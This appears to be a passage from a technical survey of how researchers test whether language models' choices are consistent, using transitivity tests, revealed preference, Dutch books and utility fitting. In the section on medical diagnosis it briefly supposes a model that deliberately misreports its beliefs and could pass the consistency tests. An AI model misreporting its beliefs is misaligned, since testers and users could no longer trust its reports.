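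The reasoning models' choices also closely matched those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models. The match was weaker when Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, though the change was modest for most reasoning models. Such lists can make the arithmetic less obvious, but they only suggest the probabilities. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to lotteries with known probabilities, so an apparent violation might come from a different estimate of the odds.

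A chooser who always takes the higher average payoff satisfies all four axioms, so strong reasoning models should do well on almost any test that uses money and stated probabilities. There is no such calculation for moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports on five models that each faced 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and no model's answers did in all 12 sets. Models followed a ranking decisively in only 8 of the 60, choosing the same way at least nine times out of ten in every comparison. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. Its answers fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for 6 of the 8 decisive ones.

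## Telling inconsistent preferences from noise and wording

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. A single cycle among three comparisons is therefore weak evidence of inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst but picks the wrong option in 10 per cent of its answers. If a tester asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 9 per cent of the time, even though the ranking never changes.

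Repeating the questions helps separate noise from real inconsistency. It doesn't help with a model that reacts to the order or wording of the options, because such a model can give the same biased answer every time.

### Two statistical models of a variable chooser

*Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is a, b, c on Mondays; b, c, a on Wednesdays; and c, a, b on Fridays. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses a over b 20 times, b over c 20 times, and c over a 20 times. Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices, as it did for the three voters in the majority cycle.

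The fixed-ranking model is one of two common ways to describe a chooser who is transitive but variable. It assumes that the chooser has one ranking and makes errors less than half the time. Under this model, a chooser who picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, must also pick a over c at least half the time. The adviser fails this test.

In the random-ranking model, the chooser draws a ranking at random for each answer. To see what this implies, take the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a". No ranking makes all three true, since that would be a cycle, and no ranking makes all three false, since that would be the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. The probability of choosing a over b is the chance of drawing a ranking in which a is above b, so the three probabilities add up to the average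 number of true statements:

1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

The two models can disagree in either direction:

| a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum | Fixed ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Fails | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Passes | Passes |

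The problem in the third row is easy to miss. If a is above b in 90 per cent of the rankings and b is above c in 90 per cent, then both hold in at least 80 per cent, so the chooser can pick c over a at most 20 per cent of the time.

A language model that behaved like the adviser would do badly on a test that included each question once. If it drew a new ranking for every answer, a third of its triples would contain a cycle, compared with a quarter if it answered by coin toss.

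Birnbaum (2011) objected in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that percentages can hide real cycles. In one of his examples, a person answers the three questions 100 times, and the answers form a cycle in one direction 66 times and in the other direction 34 times. Every set of answers is cyclic, yet the three probabilities add up to 1.98, which passes the test. Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at whole sets of answers. This is difficult with a language model. Grouping answers from separate conversations adds no information because nothing connects them, and within one conversation the model can see its earlier answers, which may affect later ones.

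His suggestion to estimate the error rate from repeated questions is easier to apply. A chooser with error rate e gives different answers to a repeated question with probability 2e(1−e). If a language model contradicts itself on 18 per cent of repeated questions, and all the questions are equally error-prone, its error rate is 10 per cent. Errors alone would then produce cycles in about 9 per cent of triples, so they could not explain a rate of 30 per cent.

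### Deciding between the models

To decide which statistical model fits, a tester asks each question many times and calculates a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the observed answers under one model divided by their probability under another. Each of these probabilities is an average over all the choice probabilities that the model allows. Testers usually compare a model with a baseline that allows any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones.

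Suppose a language model chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, each 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the Bayes factors against the baseline, assuming every combination of choice probabilities is equally likely beforehand.

| Answers to each question | Fixed ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.50 |

After 20 answers to each question, the evidence favors the random-ranking model over one ranking with errors by only about 2 to 1, but after 200 it does so by more than 100 to 1, and the tester can reject the single ranking.

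With three options, the random-ranking model allows two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities, so its Bayes factor can't rise above 1.5, however many answers the tester collects. With five options, it allows only 5 per cent and the fixed-ranking model allows 12 per cent, according to *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), so their Bayes factors can reach about 20 and 8. A tester who wants evidence for transitivity, and not only against it, should therefore use more than three options.

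### Results for gambles

Song and colleagues applied both statistical models to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old. They used five sets of five gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising and the prize falling at each step. They gave the language models every pair in both orders and in six formats, with chances written as fractions or percentages and prizes written with or without a currency. They used 10 random seeds and collected 60,000 choices in total.

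The researchers calculated 600 Bayes factors and counted a violation when the data favoured the baseline by more than about 3 to 1. They found 11 violations, ten of the random-ranking model and one of the fixed-ranking model. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Six of the 11 occurred when the question used percentages and dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

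These results are weaker evidence of transitivity than they appear, because Song and colleagues combined the two orders before testing. A model that always picked the first gamble would then choose each gamble exactly half the time. The random-ranking model predicts this very well, so the Bayes factor would be close to its maximum of 20. The Bayes factors for the base models consistently favoured the random-ranking model, but coin tosses or a tendency to pick the first option would have given the same result.

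### Results for moral choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoids this problem by testing each order separately. Each set of answers contains 21 choices about which of two acts is worse, one for each pair of seven moral principles. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the models' token scores, so they didn't need repeated sampling or Bayes factors. As the previous section reported, 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, far more than expected by chance, since a set of random answers would fit one only about once in 400 tries.

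Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted the random-ranking model. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed five times each and Grok 4.1 Fast three times, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash never passed. However, the researchers scored this test as pass or fail, and a confident model can fail by a tiny margin. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.03 add up to 2.01, just over the limit of 2.

The effect of order is more worrying. The 60 sets form 30 pairs that differ only in which act came first, and the swap changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of them. In one order, Grok's answers ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst act in its set, followed by eating pizza off a dead body. After the swap, those two acts ranked as the least bad, and cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman ranked as the worst.

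Averaging each model's 12 sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then passed both tests, with nearly the same ranking of principles. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can also hide cycles. Suppose a model chooses a over b, b over c and c over a 90 per cent of the time in one order and 10 per cent of the time in the other. It has a strong cycle in each order, but in opposite directions, so the averages are all 50 per cent and the model passes. Testers should therefore check each order and wording separately before combining them.

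Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more support for the idea of several rankings. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

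Chawla and colleagues first tested a strict version of the fixed-ranking model, in which each item has a score and random noise affects every comparison in the same way. Under this model, if a beats b 70 per cent of the time and b beats c 80 per cent of the time, a must beat c at least 80 per cent of the time. The language models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every task, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

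The researchers then modeled each language model as having several rankings, each with its own errors, which often predicted its answers better. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. The researchers suggest that models can have several rankings because they absorb the conflicting values of many writers. That can't be the whole explanation, because fitting Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives, which have a correct order, took more than four rankings. Some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing.

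The two studies of moral choices are compatible. Chawla and colleagues allowed for errors within each of several rankings, and their fixed-ranking model was harder to satisfy.

Another design makes noise a less likely explanation. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles that include a slightly improved version of an option A, called A+. Any ranking that places A+ above A, and A above B, also places A+ above B. An AI model should therefore choose A+ over B at least as often as A over B. If it always prefers A+ to A, but chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and A+ over B only 40 per cent, neither the fixed-ranking nor the random-ranking model can explain its answers.

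### Willingness to pay

Some AI assistants estimate what a user would pay for things and then choose on the user's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates agree with each other. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received a short description of a user's priorities and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotels. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times.

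Models answered two kinds of question. In the first, they estimated the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they were given two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $220 and $400 for a flight that costs $360. The user would then gain $80 from the first flight and $40 from the second, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's answer to the second kind of question is instead that the second flight could cost $20 more, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

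The researchers checked two conditions:

- *Equivalence*: the two kinds of question should give the same difference between two offers.
- *Paths*: if moving from offer A to offer M is worth $30 and moving from M to B is worth $20, moving from A to B should be worth $50.

For equivalence, the two answers differed by more than noise could easily explain in 42 per cent of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and in up to 88 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The preferred offer clearly switched in 1 to 6 of each model's 48 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most switches, while GPT-5.5 and one other model had only one each. The path condition failed less often, in 6 to 69 per cent of comparisons, and the preferred offer rarely changed. Qwen's 6 per cent is about what chance alone would produce, because the test wrongly reports a difference about 5 per cent of the time.

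Qwen was not the most consistent model, though. When Ford and colleagues fitted dollar values to all of each model's answers, Qwen had the largest remaining errors for both flights (5 per cent of the price) and hotels (45 per cent). Yet its flight answers failed the equivalence test in only 5 of 18 comparisons, while GPT-5.5, with an error of 4 per cent, failed in all 18. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more between attempts, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Testers should therefore report the size of an inconsistency as well as whether it is statistically significant.

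Preferences can fail the path condition and still be transitive. If switching from A to M is worth $30, from M to B $20, and from A to B $40, the two steps total $50 instead of $40, but B still ranks highest and A lowest. The tests also assume that a dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true for somebody on a tight budget. They concern a model's estimates of a user's preferences, not the model's own preferences.

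*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a similar gap, in which models pick the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. One suggested explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a selling price draws attention to the size of the prize.

### Controls for order, wording and settings

A tester can find many of these effects by changing one feature of the question at a time.

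| What the tester changes | What a problem looks like in the data |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | The model picks the first option in both orders, so each option wins half the time overall |
| Labels | The choice follows the letter A or the number 1 wherever it appears |
| Wording | The model is consistent within each wording, but the favourite changes between wordings |
| Temperature | The model passes at one setting and fails at another |
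| Allowing "indifferent" | Cycles disappear, or the model answers "indifferent" to everything |
| Reasoning on or off | The preference exists in only one mode |

Testers need to keep the results for the two orders separate, because an indifferent model and a model that always picks the first option both pick each option about half the time overall. The indifferent model does so in either order, while the other picks a given option 100 per cent of the time in one order and never in the other. Labels need a separate check, because a tester who always calls the first option "A" can't tell a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter.

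Evidence about wording is mixed. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no clear winner and found that seemingly unimportant changes to the question could shift preferences radically. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) found that nine open models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and products stayed stable when the prompt, order and temperature changed, and that the choice of model mattered more than the wording. A tester can't assume either result will hold for a new set of questions.

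Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so a 51 per cent preference looks the same as a 99 per cent preference, and repeating the question adds almost nothing. Lower temperatures also exaggerate preferences. If a model answers with a single token, a 60 per cent preference at temperature 1 becomes a 69 per cent preference at temperature 0.5. Three cyclic preferences of 60 per cent add up to 1.8, which passes the random-ranking test, but three of 69 per cent add up to nearly 2.08, which fails. Temperature doesn't affect the fixed-ranking test, because changing it never moves a preference across 50 per cent.

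A model that can't answer "indifferent" has to break ties, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choices that split close to 50-50 are especially likely to produce false cycles in small samples. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult moral cases, or say they are picking at random. If a test does allow "indifferent", the tester should report how often the model used it, because a model that always gives that answer will pass without ever producing a cycle.

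The moral values study measured preferences from the probabilities of the first token, which exist before any reasoning, so it used models with reasoning turned off. Its results therefore don't show how GPT-5.2 would rank the same acts after reasoning. To measure preferences with reasoning turned on, the tester has to run the model many times and count its final answers.

### Ratings, choices and actions

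Many researchers study models' values with questionnaires written for people. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) summarises earlier work in which results changed with the language of the prompt, the response format, the order of the questions and the answer options. Researchers turned to choices between two options partly because models struggle to use rating scales consistently. In one study that used such choices, covering 23 models and 500 outcomes, preferences stayed coherent through translation into seven languages and changes to the phrasing and labels.

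Results may be stable within each question format but differ between formats. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of open models on 5,144 situations, mostly moral and practical dilemmas. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote their own answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The answer GLM-4.7 wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

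Ratings predicted choices to some extent. Among the 17 versions with usable data, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' requirements for a reliable effect. The order of the options affected choices in all 18 versions that qualified for that test. Ten leaned towards the first option, by up to 16 percentage points, and eight towards the second, by up to 11.

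The models' ratings agreed less with their written answers than with their choices. Chetvergov and colleagues used other models to score each response for ten basic values, such as security and achievement, and compared the resulting rankings of values. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since different scoring models often disagreed about the same text.

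None of these tasks required a model to act on its choice, so they compare different ways of stating a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites earlier evidence that the values that models report don't predict even their later judgments. To find out what an agent does, a tester would have to build the same trade-off into a task. For example, the tester could ask a model whether a given user would pay $50 more for a flight that is two hours shorter, then have it book that user a flight from a list with the same prices and times, and compare the booking with the answer.

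## Measuring how far a whole set of choices is from any utility function

A system can pass tests on small groups of questions and still make choices that no utility function fits. Suppose a model prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, and the tester never asks it to compare a with c or b with d. No three of its answers form a cycle, but all four together do. Economists deal with this by checking whether any utility function could have produced all of a chooser's decisions together. They can also measure how far the decisions are from fitting one, which distinguishes a system that makes one small slip from one that contradicts itself constantly.

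### Revealed preference

The method comes from the study of shoppers, where an economist can see what someone bought and what everything cost, but not what they wanted. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y costs the same or less, the purchase reveals that they find x at least as good as y. These revealed preferences can form chains, so if one purchase reveals x over y and another reveals y over z, together they reveal x over z.

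The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, the shopper never buys y when x costs less. Otherwise, the shopper would be paying more for something no better.

Suppose an AI system has $10 to spend on apples and oranges on each of two days:

| | Prices (apple, orange) | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
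|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1, $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2, $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

On each day the system could have bought the other bundle and kept $2. The two purchases reveal opposite preferences, so they violate GARP. If the system had bought six apples and two oranges on day 1, and two apples and six oranges on day 2, it would have passed. Each of those bundles would have cost $14 on the other day, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them.

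The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function must be one for which extra money is always useful. Without this requirement, a function that gave every bundle the same score would explain any set of purchases.

Afriat's theorem turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. The tester tries to assign a utility to each bundle and a positive value to an extra dollar on each day. If another bundle was $2 cheaper than the one the system bought, its utility must be lower by at least the value of $2 that day. In the example, the day 2 bundle was $2 cheaper on day 1, so it must have the lower utility. But the day 1 bundle was $2 cheaper on day 2, so it must have the lower utility too, and no numbers can satisfy both conditions.

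### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat later introduced the critical cost efficiency index to measure the size of a violation. The tester counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the rejected bundle was cheaper by some margin, and widens the margin until the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 per cent of what the system spent. The contradiction disappears once the tester counts only bundles that cost less than that, so the index is 0.8. A system with no violations scores 1.

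The usual reading is that the system wasted up to 20 per cent of its budget, but Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index. The index can also miss a violation. Suppose apples and oranges both cost $1, and a system buys four apples and six oranges when it could have had six apples and four oranges for the same $10. Apples then rise to $2. The system now buys six apples and four oranges for $16, though its earlier bundle would cost only $14. This violates GARP, but the first comparison was an exact tie, so even the smallest margin removes that comparison and the index is 1. Andrews proves that if the system always spends its whole budget, a tester can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then have probability zero.

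Another measure is how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. In the first example, the trader could buy each bundle for $8 on the day it was cheaper and sell it to the system for $10 on the other day, making $4 on sales of $20. Such measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a small change in what the system buys.

### Why some of these tests are easy to pass

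A system that spends its whole budget each time can't violate GARP if the budgets don't cross. If it has $10 one day and $20 the next, at the same prices, whatever it buys for $20 was unaffordable the day before, so the two purchases can't contradict each other.

In the apples and oranges example, the budget lines cross, but a system that divided its money at random would pass 8 times out of 9. It fails only if, on both days, it picks a bundle from the third of the budget line that it could also have afforded on the other day. If the system has only $6 on day 2, the lines cross near one end, and random choices pass about 95 per cent of the time.

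Another problem is that when prices hardly change, even very inconsistent choices score high on the efficiency index. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $1.10 on day 1, and the prices swap on day 2. A system that spent everything on the more expensive fruit both days would still score 0.91.

The best-known result comes from a 2023 study, described by Andrews, in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, better than people in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Adding budgets makes a test harder because each new purchase can contradict any earlier one, and language models can be tested with more budgets because they can answer far more questions than human volunteers. Andrews also cites a later study in which GARP violations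 became much more common when the prompt gave the model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert".

### Moral choices compared with random ones

The simplest way to check whether a test is too easy is to give it to a random chooser. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) included this check in a GARP test of 39 models, which are now old. The models faced five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits greatly, with answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In each of 160 rounds, a model picked the option that best fitted its preferences from a list of typically 100, each of which was a full set of five answers. Seror designed the lists to work like budgets so that GARP would apply.

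Seror then generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if its consistency index was higher than that of 95 per cent of the random sets. Seven of the 39 models passed, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed.

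It is doubtful that the seven had more stable moral principles than the rest. One was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, while the much larger Mixtral 8x7B did not pass. Comparing 100 rows of numbers is hard in itself, and one Mistral model's output included a note that its answer was "just a random selection". Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers. For the seven, these lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to neutral. Numbers picked at random from the scale would average 2.5, so these estimates may partly reflect noise.

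### Penalties for beliefs, purchases and bets

*Revealed Rationality* proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate and train AI systems. Andrews sets out three penalties, which a tester can calculate from a model's answers without knowing the correct ones.

| What the model does | Penalty | When the penalty is zero |
|---|---|---|
| States probabilities for related events | The profit a bettor can guarantee | One probability distribution fits all the statements |
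| Divides a budget among goods | 1 minus the efficiency index | One utility function explains the purchases, if there are no exact ties |
| Divides a budget among tickets that pay out in different events | 1 minus a similar index | One probability distribution and one utility function together explain the purchases |

The first penalty relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The tester treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that makes a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated probabilities.

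Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and the chance of no rain at 40 per cent. A bettor sells the model two tickets at those odds, one that pays 50 cents if it rains and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is this guaranteed profit of 5 cents, the largest that anyone can lock in from bets with a total stake of $1. It also measures how far the model is from coherence, because the nearest coherent forecast, 65 and 35 per cent, changes each number by 5 percentage points.

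The third penalty tests subjective expected utility, a version of the theory in which choosers supply their own probabilities. It uses a condition that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. A system can satisfy GARP and still fail, as in this example, where every ticket pays $1:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2 | $1 | 6 rain, 4 dry |
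| Day 2 | $1 | $1 | 1 rain, 2 dry |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the day 1 tickets would have cost $10 on day 2, when the system spent only $3. But on day 1 the system bought more rain tickets than dry ones, even though rain tickets cost twice as much. If each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the one before, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. On day 2 it bought more dry tickets than rain ones when both cost the same, so under the same assumption it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. The system can't hold both beliefs at once, so its beliefs would have to have changed between the two days.

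To get a score, the tester ignores small differences between payouts, much as the efficiency index ignores small savings. The day 1 purchase no longer counts once the tester ignores cases where the smaller payout is at least two thirds of the larger, so the index is 2/3 and the penalty is 1/3.

A penalty here doesn't always mean that the system is irrational. The condition assumes that the chooser doesn't enjoy risk, so a chooser who does can fail it while maximising expected utility. A chooser can also fail it by needing money more when it rains, or by disliking unknown odds. Andrews points to weaker conditions that allow both of these preferences, and found no study that had applied the original condition to a language model.

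For training, Andrews suggests generating many choice problems, collecting the model's answers and adding the penalty to the other training signals. A second model could search for problems that expose inconsistencies. Each batch could include several wordings of the same problem, so that reacting to the wording is also penalized. But the model should keep the same role throughout a batch, because it isn't clear that a forecaster and an investor ought to agree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch books as a training objective.

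*Revealed Rationality* contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that this training would work. The closest evidence Andrews cites is a study in which researchers trained models to forecast real events. The models' forecasts became harder to exploit, even though the training didn't target consistency.

### Dutch books against language models

Researchers have found Dutch books against several models. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was vulnerable to them because it didn't recognise when two statements were equivalent. In 2025, Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper reported that language models' incoherent probabilities could be directly exploited through Dutch books, and their cyclic preferences through money pumps. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. However, a Dutch book works only if the model will bet at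 its stated odds, and a money pump works only if the model accepts each trade.

The largest test so far is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). The researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events, and the models answered each question in a separate session. The researchers then calculated the largest profit that a hypothetical bettor could guarantee from these probabilities.

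For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, estimated the chance of a small fall at 40 per cent, the chance of a small rise at 38.33 per cent, and the chance of one or the other at 81.67 per cent. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

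The guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked, the lowest of the 15 models. The highest was 20 cents, against Mistral Small 3.2. Making its forecasts coherent would typically have required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included a news headline about the company or an irrelevant remark. The remark with the largest effect was a note from the user, who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Such notes could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

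Random variation was not the main cause of the inconsistency, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five attempts. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B can produce coherent forecasts when the related events are in one prompt, but it doesn't work out how they are related when the prompt contains only one question.

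### Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

A model could give coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes a way to test for this in medical diagnosis. The method identifies cases where the probabilities a model reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) develop two such tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

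The researchers showed a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the model saw the same details and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers knew which patients really had the condition but made no assumption about how bad the model considered each kind of mistake.

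The first test checks whether the model's decisions reflect knowledge that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it mainly in those who have it. If 30 per cent were its real belief, its diagnoses would not help predict which of these patients were ill. The second test checks whether, as its stated probability rises, the model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

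Yamin and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5 on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the probability often left out only a little information. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15 per cent for Llama. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed the second test.

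The models also had trouble with probability. When a detail about a patient is unknown, the patient's chance of having a condition should equal the average of their chances under each possible value of that detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' answers departed from this rule more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so testers should check both decisions and probabilities.

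Passing the decision tests proves little by itself. A model that reports random probabilities and acts at random passes the first test, because its decisions contain no information about the patient. A model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could also pass.

If a model's stated beliefs explain its decisions, a tester can then estimate the model's utilities, for example how much more weight it gives to avoiding a missed diagnosis than to avoiding a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates utilities from models' diagnostic choices and studies how to steer models towards goals that a user specifies.

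### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Most of the debate about whether language models have utility functions concerns choices between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value.

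They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². For every answer, the chooser draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 and 0, and each has variance 0.5, the chooser picks the better one 84 per cent of the time. This is a special case of the random-ranking model from the previous section.

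Mazeika and colleagues found that this model predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. They reported several other signs that coherence increases with scale:

- The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, against 25 per cent for coin tosses.
- Larger models chose more decisively and kept their preferences when the order of the options changed.
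- The utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Simple statistical tools could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity more accurately.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

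The cycle rate is less impressive than it looks, because many comparisons between such different outcomes are easy. The lottery result is better evidence for expected utility theory, but a model could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still do badly in this comparison if their scale differed from the Thurstonian one. The Thurstonian scale comes from how often a model picks each option, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from preferences between lotteries.

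Mazeika and colleagues' evidence that models express indifference by favouring one letter is also inconclusive. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers argued that these answers expressed indifference, and they averaged the two orders to turn them into a 50–50 preference. The utilities then predicted other choices better, but averaging would also help if the models had weak preferences that a bias towards one letter had overridden.

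### Criticisms and follow-ups

The main criticism is that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. *Incoherent Values?* tested this by varying the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each of 100 outcomes, the researchers wrote three worse and three better variations, making a seven-step ladder from worst to best. Models then compared every step with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose each step at least as often as the step below it.

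Each model was given 3,000 such tests, one for every pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome. On average, 59.5 per cent of the results were free of reversals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, scored 80.1 per cent. The models could order the steps themselves, preferring the better step about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two directly. Their choices were least coherent on religion and personal freedom.

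Larger models were not consistently better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3 per cent, the larger Mini 54.1 per cent and the full GPT-5.4 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores by 33, 20 and 17 percentage points respectively, but Mini still scored highest. This weakens the claim that coherence increases with scale, though companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

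Under the pass rule, a model fails if its results dip even slightly between steps, but it passes with a flat line if it always rejects the ladder's outcome. Opus 4.6's results were noticeably flat, which may have helped its score. By a more forgiving measure, the models' choices were close to a steadily rising pattern, and a ladder's steps usually helped predict held-out choices. This study and *Utility Engineering* both found that the models' preferences have a direction, so they disagree about how precise those preferences are.

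Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed the earlier result in newer models and then asked whether the preferences affect anything else. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over countries, religions, animal species and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

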